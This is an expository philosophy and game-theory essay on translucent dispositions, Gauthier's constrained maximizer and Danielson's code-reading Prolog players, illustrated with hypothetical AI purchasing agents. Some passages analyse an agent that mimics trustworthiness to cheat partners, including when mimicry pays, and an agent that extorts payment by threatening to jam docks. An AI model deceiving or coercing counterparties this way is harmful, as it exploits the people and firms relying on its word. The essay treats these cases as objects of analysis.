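# Translucent dispositions and cooperation with partly readable AI agents

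## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and what it means to read a disposition

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as keeping bargains with anyone who keeps theirs or breaking them whenever that is beneficial. An agent is translucent when others can tell its disposition better than chance but not with certainty. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality around this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that people do well to be trustworthy partly because they cannot fully hide whether they are. Economists and computer scientists later modelled agents that can partly read one another's dispositions. The idea now has practical uses because other parties can sometimes inspect an AI agent's code, instructions or internal activity before dealing with it. Most of this research starts from a small game, the prisoner's dilemma.

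### Why defection dominates

The prisoner's dilemma is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation who had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred consecutive times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long term. If both confess, both go to prison with a promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

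Trade has the same structure. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each leave their buying to an AI agent. Alder has a spare batch of cable and Birch has a spare batch of connectors. Each batch is worth 1 to the company that holds it and 2 to the other, so the agents agree to swap. Each agent must then tell its own warehouse to ship or hold back before it can learn what the other agent chose. The companies will never deal again, they are in different countries, and the sum is too small to sue over.

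If both ship, each company ends up with the batch it wanted, worth 2. If both hold back, each keeps what it had, worth 1. If only one ships, the other company has both batches, worth 3, and the one that shipped has nothing. Alder's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Birch ships | Birch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder ships** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder holds back** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game of this shape with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general formula for exchanges. If each item is worth V to its holder and kV to the other side, with k > 1, then S = 0, P = V, R = kV and T = V + kV. Setting V = 1 and k = 2 gives the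 numbers above.

If Birch ships, Alder gets 2 by shipping and 3 by holding back. If Birch holds back, Alder gets 0 by shipping and 1 by holding back. Holding back is better by 1 in either case, so it is the strictly dominant move. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both companies hold back and end with 1 when they could each have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. Alder's agent can reach this choice knowing only its own payoffs, with no view about how Birch's agent thinks. A promise to ship doesn't help, because an agent that plans to hold back has just as much reason to make one as an agent that plans to ship.

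Letting one side go first does not help either. Once the cable has arrived, Birch's agent gets 3 if it keeps the connectors and 2 if it sends them, so it keeps them. Alder's agent foresees this and never sends the cable. David Hume described this version in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. They could help each other, but neither trusts the other to return the help, so both lose their harvests.

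### Why only one deal

Two companies that trade every month are playing a repeated game rather than a one-shot game. If Birch holds back in March, Alder can hold back in April, and the prospect of losing April's gain may keep Birch cooperating. In a series with no fixed end, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. John Nash pointed this out in comments that Flood printed in his 1952 report on the RAND experiment. Nash described the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects and always defecting after that. In theory, a known last round removes this equilibrium. Both sides defect in the last round because it is a one-shot game, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. People do not seem to reason this way. They play long series of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except near the end.

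Reputation works like repetition, except that third parties do the punishing. Both give a purely selfish agent a reason to ship, because future business is worth more than the 1 it could gain today by not shipping. But if the selfish agent and the reliable agent both ship, we can't tell whether reliability earns anything that selfish calculation would not. In a single deal with no later consequences, the two agents act differently, so we can compare what each earns.

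Setting reputation aside removes the agent's concern for its future business, but its past conduct can still serve as evidence. Birch might obtain the logs of a thousand earlier deals and infer from them what sort of agent Alder has, even if that agent doesn't care what goes into the next log.

### Acts, intentions and dispositions

The order to ship is an act. The plan Alder's agent makes at noon for what to order at one o'clock is an intention. The agent's disposition is the tendency that determines what it actually orders, given what it believes about its partner. That tendency includes how firmly the agent keeps to its earlier plans.

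Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, distinguished the first two with a story. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you earn the money, it reaches your account hours before the time for drinking, and you keep it whether or not you drink. You therefore have to form the intention knowing that by the afternoon you will have every reason not to drink. Kavka concluded that a clear-headed person could not form it, because intentions depend on the reasons one expects to have for acting.

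Alder's agent is in a similar position. At noon it may sincerely plan to ship, but at one o'clock holding back still yields 1 more. If it decides afresh each time by looking at the payoffs, it will abandon the plan. A reader is anyone who tries to tell another agent's disposition before deciding whether to cooperate with it. A reader who saw only the noon plan would learn little, because the reader needs to know whether this is the kind of agent that will still follow its plan at one o'clock. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this approach when he shifted the question from how to play the game to how to design its players. He treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and the player cannot reconsider it at the moment of action.

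The disposition that matters most in what follows is conditional cooperation. An agent that ships to everybody is dependable, but anyone who recognizes it will take its goods and send nothing. The reliable cooperator that interests Gauthier, which he calls a constrained maximizer, ships only to partners it expects to ship too.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, found two accounts of such a disposition in Gauthier's writings and thought them hard to reconcile. A disposition could be a mechanism, such as a habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it would prefer at the time. It could also be an acquired preference for cooperating with others who share it, strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Alder could plausibly build either into its purchasing agent. It could wrap the agent in software that releases the goods automatically once certain conditions hold,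 or train the agent until keeping bargains is one of its aims. On the second reading, if shipping to a like-minded partner carries a satisfaction worth 1.5, then shipping yields 3.5 against 3 for holding back, so defection no longer dominates and the agent is not in a prisoner's dilemma. The figures 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore have to stand for what the company ends up with in its warehouse, leaving out whatever the agent itself may like or dislike about keeping its word.

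It also matters whether we ask about having a disposition or about acting on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. The robber sees him take it, understands that threats are now useless, and leaves. Taking the drug was a good idea, but the things the man does under its influence, such as burning his own manuscripts, do him no good. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it. Gauthier denied this for dispositions that benefit the person who has them. But both could agree that some dispositions are worth having because of how others respond to them. We can ask whether a reliable agent is worth fielding for Alder on these grounds without first settling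 whether the agent is rational at the moment it ships.

### How much others can see

An agent is opaque if others cannot tell its disposition at all, and transparent if they can tell it with certainty. If Alder's agent is opaque, Birch's order cannot depend on what kind of agent Alder has. A reliable agent then attracts no more shipments than an unreliable one, and it gives up 1 every time it ships. Suppose instead that both agents are transparent and Birch's is a reliable cooperator. Birch ships if Alder's agent is also reliable and holds back otherwise, so Alder earns 2 with a reliable agent and 1 with an unreliable one.

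Between these extremes, a reader sometimes rejects reliable agents and sometimes accepts unreliable ones, so it takes two numbers to describe the reader's accuracy. The acceptance rate is the share of reliable agents that the reader judges reliable, and the false acceptance rate is the share of unreliable agents that the reader judges reliable. A perfect reader has rates of 1 and 0. A reader who learns nothing has two equal rates. For example, someone who trusts nine agents in ten without looking accepts 90 per cent of the reliable agents and 90 per cent of the unreliable ones. Dispositions are translucent when the reader is imperfect but has a higher acceptance rate than false acceptance rate.

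Wapner (2024), for example, adds an imperfect lie detector to Kavka's puzzle. He reports current estimates that lie detection correctly identifies both true and false statements about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but warns that the real accuracy is difficult to determine. These estimates correspond to an acceptance rate of 0.7 to 0.8 and a false acceptance rate of 0.2 to 0.3. However, a lie detector tests a statement about what someone now intends, and for the reasons above, someone trying to read a disposition wants to know more than that.

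How readable an agent is depends on who is reading it. Alder's agent may be close to transparent to the engineers who built it but nearly opaque to Birch, which sees only a few messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individual people, since they often have to deliberate in public before they act. Some agents also have reason to disguise their dispositions. Parfit objected to Gauthier that the best position would be to look trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. A mimic is an unreliable agent that shows the signs of a reliable one, and the more mimics go undetected, the less informative those signs become.

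### The reader as a predictor

Newcomb's problem is an older philosophical puzzle about agents whose dispositions can be read accurately. You see a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a good record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand more whatever the opaque box contains. Yet most people who take only the opaque box leave with a million, while most who take both leave with a thousand.

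Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. The other prisoner's silence corresponds to the million in Newcomb's problem, and your own confession to the thousand. You get the million if and only if the other prisoner stays silent. Nothing you do now affects the other's choice, but it is some guide to yours because the two of you are somewhat alike. Lewis argued that the prediction need not be made in advance or believed by anyone. The problem requires only some process, independent of your choice, whose outcome could warrant a prediction. His main example is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and watches what it does. Nobody can do this with a person, but if Birch could obtain a copy of Alder's agent, it could run a mock deal and look at the result.

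The predictor does not have to be very accurate. Lewis calculated that, with a million and a thousand dollars at stake, taking one box has the higher non-causal expected value once the predictor's average reliability passes 0.5005. For prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, his formula puts the threshold at 0.75. Lewis himself thought one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma, however accurate the prediction. Not everyone agrees that the two puzzles are the same, and Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez are among those who see significant differences.

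Newcomb's problem resembles the case of the purchasing agents because Birch's agent reads Alder's before deciding. Alder's agent gives its order after the reading is over, so the order cannot change it. But the same disposition that produces the order also shaped the reading, so agents that ship tend to meet partners that ship. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) used the parallel with the prisoner's dilemma to explain why people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem divide. He argued that taking one box is right if the game goes on indefinitely and taking two is right if it happens once.

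Newcomb's predictor has nothing to gain from leaving the box empty, but Birch's agent, even when it is sure that Alder will ship, gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by shipping. Accurate reading therefore doesn't produce cooperation by itself. Birch's agent must also be disposed to ship to agents it finds reliable, and Alder's agent must be able to tell that Birch's agent has this disposition.

Decision theorists disagree about what Alder's agent should do once the reading is over. A causal decision theorist counts only what the act causes, and so holds back. An evidential decision theorist also counts what the act indicates, and ships if shipping is strong enough evidence that Birch is shipping too. A functional decision theorist, as defined in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output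 would have the best results. This favours shipping when Birch's reading tracks that function closely enough.

Alder's managers face an easier choice than their agent does. They pick the agent before anyone reads it, so their choice affects the reading. Even a causal decision theorist can therefore tell them to install a reliable agent if Birch's agent reads well enough and rewards reliability. How accurate the reading must be is much less obvious. A reliable agent loses a deal it deserved if Birch's agent wrongly takes it for a cheat. If the reliable agent mistakes a mimic for a partner, it ships and gets 0, while the mimic gets 3. When is it better to be a reliable cooperator if others can read you only imperfectly?

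## Gauthier's translucent agents

Gauthier answered this question with a short calculation. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) presents Gauthier's whole project as a reply to the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that people need a sovereign to punish those who break their word. Gauthier wanted a reply that would hold without a sovereign, so he compared how two kinds of agent would fare among others who can partly read them.

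### The constrained maximizer

A straightforward maximizer takes whatever act is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer starts from a joint plan, which assigns an act to each party, and carries out its own part if two conditions hold. First, if everyone followed the plan, the agent would do at least as well as if everyone acted independently, and its share would be close to fair. Second, the agent expects to come out ahead after allowing for the chance that others will not do their part. If either condition fails, it behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

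Gauthier measures fairness by the share each party gives up of the most it could hope to gain from a deal. The fair plan keeps the largest such share as small as possible, a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Alder and Birch are in identical positions, so "both ship" easily meets this rule.

Let b be the probability that Alder's agent assigns to Birch shipping. Alder's expected payoff is 2b if it ships, and its payoff is 1 if both sides hold back. A constrained maximizer compares these two payoffs, so it ships when b is above one half. A straightforward maximizer compares 2b with the expected payoff from holding back, which is 3b + (1 − b), or 2b + 1. This is always 1 more than 2b, so it holds back however likely it thinks Birch is to ship.

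Constrained maximization is more than farsighted selfishness. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points to a repeated dilemma with a known last round. Straightforward and constrained maximizers might both return favours in earlier rounds, but only a constrained maximizer still cooperates in the last round, provided it expects its partner to be another constrained maximizer.

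The rule fits deals between two parties better than it fits large groups. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids, one of whom comes to suspect a single rival of cheating. He cannot retaliate against that rival alone, because taking steroids would also cheat the honest competitors. Alder, by contrast, can exclude an unreliable partner just by keeping its cable. Excluding someone from a road or a lighthouse costs money, and Gauthier's calculation leaves out that cost.

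### Two arguments about transparent agents

Gauthier first supposed that everyone's disposition is plain to see. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as setting out two opposing arguments, each meant to settle which kind of agent it is better to be.

The first takes the behaviour of others as given. A straightforward maximizer then earns 1 more from partners who ship and the same from partners who hold back, so it never does worse.

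The second argument lets the behaviour of others depend on what they see. As with the two transparent purchasing agents earlier, a reliable agent then earns 2 with a reliable partner, while an unreliable agent earns 1. With any other partner both earn 1, so constraint now never does worse and sometimes does better. Gauthier endorsed this argument. The first argument leaves out what transparency adds, because it assumes that partners would treat an agent the same way whatever they saw in it. In McClennen's summary, the constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities it gets, not from the choices it makes. It gives up 1 each time it ships, but a straightforward maximizer would never have had a willing partner to cheat.

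### Deriving the inequality

Nobody is that easy to read, and Gauthier credited a comment of Parfit's with making him drop the assumption that people are. In *Morals by Agreement* he treats people as translucent, so the calculation has to include the chance that they misread each other.

He put the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays u″, mutual defection pays u′, and being exploited pays 0. Three more quantities describe the population and its powers of recognition:

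- r is the share of constrained maximizers, and so the chance that a partner met at random is one.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize it, while the other sees what it is dealing with and exploits it.

When neither agent in a meeting cooperates, each gets u′. We can therefore start with u′ for both kinds of agent, then add the expected gains and subtract the expected losses from other outcomes.

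A constrained maximizer meets another with chance r. They succeed in cooperating with chance p, and each then gains u″ − u′. It meets a straightforward maximizer with chance 1 − r, falls for it with chance q, and then loses the whole of u′. Its expected payoff is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gains only when it meets a constrained one and deceives it, which happens with chance rq and brings an extra 1 − u′. Its expected payoff is

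u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second:

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′.

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) leaves the ratio of p to q on its own:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

The first term on the right, which measures temptation, is the gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperating with one. The second, which measures exposure, is the loss from being cheated divided by the same gain from cooperating, multiplied by the ratio of straightforward maximizers to constrained ones.

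The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this scale once we divide them by 3, which makes u″ two thirds and u′ one third. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, so the condition shrinks to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

The table gives this threshold for three populations. The last two columns show what each kind of agent earns, on the earlier scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2 (p/q = 4).

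| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.8, q must be below | Constrained maximizer earns | Straightforward maximizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 0.38 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

The same skill at reading others is more than enough to make constrained maximization worthwhile in the first two populations, but too little in the third. When nine partners in ten are straightforward maximizers, a constrained maximizer has few chances to gain and many to be cheated. It ends up with 0.90, less than the 1 it would get by never shipping to anyone.

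With these payoffs, successful recognition has to be more than twice as likely as successful deception, even when almost all agents are constrained maximizers. As r approaches 1, the exposure term disappears, but the temptation term stays at 2, because a cheat gains 2 from every cooperator it deceives while honest partners gain 1 from each other. Uzan-Milofsky therefore goes too far in inferring that where constrained maximizers are common, it matters little whether they can identify each other correctly.

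The required ratio falls as the gains from cooperation rise. If each batch were worth three times as much to the other company instead of twice, the payoffs would be 4, 3, 1 and 0, and in an evenly split population the ratio would have to exceed 2 instead of 3.

The probability p that two reliable agents accept each other is easily confused with the rate at which each accepts reliable partners. If two reliable agents judge each other separately, and each accepts reliable partners 80 per cent of the time, both accept in only 64 per cent of meetings. In another 32 per cent, only one accepts. Gauthier's calculations leave out the case where a reliable agent ships to another reliable agent and gets nothing back because the other mistook it for a cheat.

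### When the others are choosing too

For a ratio of 4, the inequality implies that an agent does better as a constrained maximizer than as a straightforward one only if the share r is above one third. Gauthier accepted this. He wrote that constraint would not be advantageous in a world of Fools, but that a community made up mostly of people who keep fair agreements would sustain itself.

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, notes that Gauthier's argument depends heavily on whether people read each other well enough and whether enough of them are already constrained. Gauthier proved that constraint is the better choice if both conditions hold, but he offered only informal speculation that actual people meet them. Sugden finds the argument strained here because it mixes a theorem about perfect reasoners with guesses about real ones.

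The calculation also treats r as a fact about the world that the agent can look up. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objected that this suits a single chooser who enters a population of rule-followers. He argued that if two rational agents face each other and both are choosing their dispositions, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

We can see part of the trouble by letting Alder and Birch each choose an agent, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2 as before. Alder's expected payoff stands first:

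| | Birch installs a constrained agent | Birch installs a straightforward agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder installs a constrained agent** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Alder installs a straightforward agent** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

The game is now what game theorists call an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each company wants to do its part if it is sure enough that the other will. If Birch installs a constrained agent, Alder should too, since 1.8 beats 1.4. If Birch installs a straightforward one, Alder should do the same, since 1 beats 0.8. Translucency makes mutual reliability stable but not inevitable. Two companies that distrust each other's choice of agent can still both reasonably install straightforward agents and end up with 1 each.

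### Why not just look reliable?

In 1986, Gauthier answered Parfit's objection from mere appearances by arguing that we are too translucent to fake trustworthiness reliably. In the inequality, a mimic is a straightforward maximizer who has raised q. Suppose half the population is constrained and p is 0.8. With q at 0.2, constrained agents earn 1.30 and straightforward maximizers earn 1.20. If better acting raises q to 0.4, constrained agents drop to 1.20 and straightforward maximizers rise to 1.40. Mimicry can therefore succeed, and the inequality can be used to calculate how high q must rise before constrained agents lose their advantage.

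Gauthier thought that constrained maximizers would get better at detection because they have so much to gain from it. This is plausible, but mimics have just as clear a reason to get better at hiding. The theory does not determine who improves faster. For human beings this is an empirical question, and the economist Robert Frank later looked for evidence in emotional signals.

Gauthier later gave up the claim that we could not deceive others. In a reply to Parfit, he suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely could be expected to outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asked what those benefits were. If an insincere promise gets you into the same deals, sincerity adds perhaps only peace of mind and a good conscience, which he thought too little for Gauthier's purposes. Gauthier's reply seems to abandon the most interesting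 part of his theory. Without translucency, p and q are equal, so their ratio is 1, which is below every threshold in the table.

Parfit added that some people can surely pass as trustworthy. Gauthier allowed that the best disposition might depend on a person's circumstances, and a talent for deception seems to be one of those circumstances. If so, the argument gives only poor liars a reason to be honest.

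### A good disposition can lead to a bad act

Even if constraint is the better disposition, it may not follow that shipping is rational when the moment comes. Gauthier replied to Parfit's example of the drugged householder that the man's mad behaviour, such as burning his manuscripts, did him good because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit had the robber watch the man swallow the drug to rule this out. The robber is then already convinced, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

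Two theories of rational action lie behind the example. On the standard self-interest theory, an act is rational if it can be expected to serve the agent best. On Gauthier's theory, an act is rational if it flows from a disposition that serves the agent best. He argued that we should adopt his theory because people who believe it become trustworthy, so others let them into agreements and they do better. Parfit replied that it is also rational on the standard theory to become trustworthy if we can, since becoming trustworthy is itself an act that serves us best. The theories differ only on whether it is rational to keep a promise afterwards when breaking it would serve us better. Parfit also argued that even if believing Gauthier's theory were good for us, that would not make the theory true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and he granted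 that these beliefs would still be false.

Gauthier developed a further argument in a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to actually retaliate. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently endorse a policy and reject the actions it requires. But as Parfit pointed out, the policy doesn't strictly require the actions. Alder wins Birch's shipment because of the disposition that Birch's agent reads in Alder's agent. Having to send the cable afterwards is a drawback of that disposition and does nothing to win the shipment.

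Duncan MacIntosh went further, arguing that cheating would be rational even if an act inherits its rationality from a rational disposition. Once the partner has committed itself, it would be rational to switch back to straightforward maximization, and cheating would inherit its rationality from that disposition. Parfit likewise noted that it would be better to lose one's trustworthiness for just long enough to break a promise.

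The best reply is McClennen's "resolute" agent. When this agent ranks the outcomes by themselves, it puts 3 above 2 like everyone else. When it has to act, however, it ranks its options as parts of a plan and prefers the one that completes the plan. It never acts against its preferences at that moment, so McClennen doubted whether "constrained" was the right word for it. He granted that most theorists regard preferences that shift with the context as a defect, but argued that in these situations they are useful and hence rational.

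This shows that a resolute agent is coherent and can do well. It doesn't show that an agent makes an error if it reconsiders the payoffs at one o'clock and holds back. Parfit seems right that the advantage of a disposition doesn't carry over to every act that comes from it. The inequality still holds, because it compares what two kinds of agent earn, not their acts. But the objection changes what a reader has to look for. An agent that is sincerely constrained at noon but has talked itself out of the constraint by one o'clock belongs among the straightforward maximizers when we count r and q.

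### Threats

Readable dispositions also help extortionists. Suppose that Birch's agent can jam both companies' loading docks, at a cost of 1 to Birch and 2 to Alder, and demands a payment of 1 not to do so. A straightforward maximizer would not carry out this threat in a one-shot encounter, because jamming the docks would cost it 1 and bring in nothing. But if Alder can tell that Birch's agent would carry out its threats, Alder pays, and Birch gains 1 without jamming anything. Like reliability, this disposition benefits Birch because others can read it. Alder can defend itself in the same way, since Birch has nothing to gain by threatening an agent that visibly ignores threats.

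Parfit used an example to challenge Gauthier's claim that it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire. Two people share a desert island, and both are transparent. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other rationally turns himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If Gauthier's claim is right, the second man should refuse to give him the coconut, even though he will die as a result.

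Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later retreated to the view that it is rational to act on a disposition only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the revised principle still implies that he should refuse, even though handing over one coconut would set him free.

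Gauthier could avoid this objection by requiring that the disposition be beneficial when the agent acts. But trustworthiness is beneficial during negotiation, and often only a burden when it is time to carry out the agreement. The requirement would therefore allow Alder's agent to keep the cable, just as it allows the islander to hand over the coconut.

Gauthier's views on fairness suggest a different reply. He held that bargaining must start from a position free of the effects of force and fraud, and he adapted a condition of John Locke's which forbids bettering your own position by worsening someone else's. Constrained maximizers could therefore refuse to deal with known extortionists. Whether this deters anyone depends on the payoffs. In the example above, Birch's agent takes 1 from its victim, exactly what it would have gained from an honest swap. Uzan-Milofsky similarly argues that predators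 in general have reason to reform only if future cooperation is worth more to them than what they can take by force.

Refusing unfair partners also means giving up some beneficial trades, which not everyone will want to do. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found. Gauthier distinguished narrowly compliant agents, who accept only fair terms, from broadly compliant ones, who accept any terms better than no deal. He favoured narrow compliance because agents who accept anything encourage others to demand most of the gains. But a broadly compliant agent can benefit when narrow compliers deter such demands, and still trade with the greedy. Koons shows that the choice between the two dispositions can itself be a prisoner's dilemma, using payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

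His remedy is an agent that insists on fair terms and cooperates only with agents that have the same disposition, so that the free riders lose their partners as well. This disposition makes fairness stable once enough agents adopt it, but it also requires agents to know much more about each other. Alder's agent would have to know whether Birch's agent will ship, how it treats third parties, and how it treats agents less strict than itself.

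### Where visible dispositions come from

The economist Ken Binmore and others charged that Gauthier's analysis is inconsistent with game theory. Whether they are right depends on what the payoffs mean. Some theorists treat a player's payoffs as a record of what that player would choose, perhaps even in the game under discussion. An agent that cooperates would then have shown that it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden defends Gauthier by defining payoffs through the choices a person would make when no other player is involved. Payoffs then describe what an agent wants but not how it will play, so a rational player can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without contradiction.

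Showing that visible dispositions are possible, however, doesn't explain why agents would have them. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier assumes people are translucent and says little about how the ability to spot dispositions exists or develops. The inequality takes p and q as given, so we can't use it to judge whether a ratio of 4 is ordinary or unrealistic. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, finds constrained maximization unrealistic mainly because it doesn't explain how an agent comes to internalize the disposition.

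According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier stopped defending the details of *Morals by Agreement* after 1993. He came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game. He also replaced the language of maximization with one of deliberation and resolve, close to McClennen's. In a 2013 retrospective essay, he rejected the idea that gave constrained maximization its name, that rational agents hold back from pursuing their own greatest utility to reach outcomes that are better for everyone.

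The agent from the previous section gets a satisfaction worth 1.5 from shipping to a like-minded partner, so mutual shipping is worth 3.5 to it and cheating is worth 3. If b is again the chance that its partner is like-minded and ships, the agent expects 3.5b from shipping and 2b + 1 from holding back, so it ships when b is above two thirds. Because it has no wish to cheat, it needs to read others only for reassurance that they will ship, and to be readable so that it can reassure them. But this assumes that the agent already cares about cooperating, and the Fool wanted a reason to care.

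How an agent gets its disposition is easier to explain when somebody builds the agent. A programmer can write the conditions for cooperating into the code and let other programs read them. Danielson set out to test Gauthier's idea this way.

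## Danielson's tournament of programs that inspect each other

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson wrote his players as short programs in the logic programming language Prolog. A program could read its partner's code and even run it before making its own move. Danielson had the programs play prisoner's dilemmas against each other and compared their scores. Each game was a single encounter because, as Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Danielson regarded cooperation for the sake of future gains as selfishness, so a player had to prove itself moral in a game with no later rounds.

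J. V. Howard had already designed players for the game in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which uses the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Danielson's main addition was to make different kinds of cooperator compete with one another.

### Four players and their scores

These four players are enough to show his main result:

- An unconditional cooperator always ships.
- An unconditional defector never ships.
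- A conditional cooperator ships if its partner would ship in return, and otherwise holds back. This is close to Gauthier's constrained maximizer.
- A reciprocal cooperator ships only if its partner would ship in return and would hold back otherwise. If the partner would ship regardless, the reciprocal cooperator keeps its own goods.

The table shows the payoffs when each player meets each of the others and a copy of itself. The row player's payoff comes first, so 3, 0 means that only the column player ships.

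| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Row player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.75 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |

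The reciprocal cooperator comes first. It does as well as the conditional cooperator against three of the four players, and earns 1 more from the unconditional cooperator by exploiting it, even though that player would have shipped anyway.

The reciprocal cooperator also never earns less than the unconditional defector against these four players. Other programs could treat it worse than they treat a defector, but it would still earn at least 1, because it ships only to partners that ship in return. In the earlier example with imperfect reading, Alder earned 0.8 instead of 1 by installing a constrained agent when Birch installed a straightforward one. Here, if Birch has to pick one of the four players, Alder can install a reciprocal cooperator without any assurance about Birch's choice.

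In a later encyclopedia article on artificial morality, Danielson wrote that in his 1992 work he had expected ethics to solve problems considered impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He noted that later work by Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms had lowered these expectations. The table is consistent with game theory because it describes a different game, in which Alder chooses a program instead of an act, and Birch's program can inspect Alder's program before it moves.

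### A moral monster?

Danielson thought that Gauthier's conditional cooperator was more generous than reason required. If a partner will cooperate whatever happens, an agent gains nothing by cooperating in return. Philipps compares a conditionally cooperative merchant, who always sells at a fair price, with a reciprocally cooperative one, who does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", according to Philipps. Danielson had reviewed *Morals by Agreement*, and Gauthier (1988) replied to him and two other reviewers, Annette Baier and Jean Hampton, in *Moral Artifice*.

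Danielson answered the charge by considering a society of conditional cooperators. They support unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit, so they indirectly support defectors too. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the defectors.

The payoffs show when this argument works. Let u be the share of unconditional cooperators in a large population, d the share of defectors, and k the combined share of conditional and reciprocal cooperators. The average payoffs are then:

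- 3u + d + k for an unconditional defector
- 2u + d + 2k for a conditional cooperator
- 3u + d + 2k for a reciprocal cooperator

A reciprocal cooperator always earns k more than a defector. A conditional cooperator earns more than a defector only if k is larger than u. If half the population cooperates unconditionally, 30 per cent cooperates conditionally and 20 per cent defects, defectors earn 2 and conditional cooperators earn 1.8. If we swap the shares of the two kinds of cooperator, defectors earn 1.6 and conditional cooperators still earn 1.8.

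Danielson was right that tolerance can let defectors survive, but only where there are enough unconditional cooperators. Once no defectors or reciprocal cooperators are left, unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional ones, so their numbers could grow.

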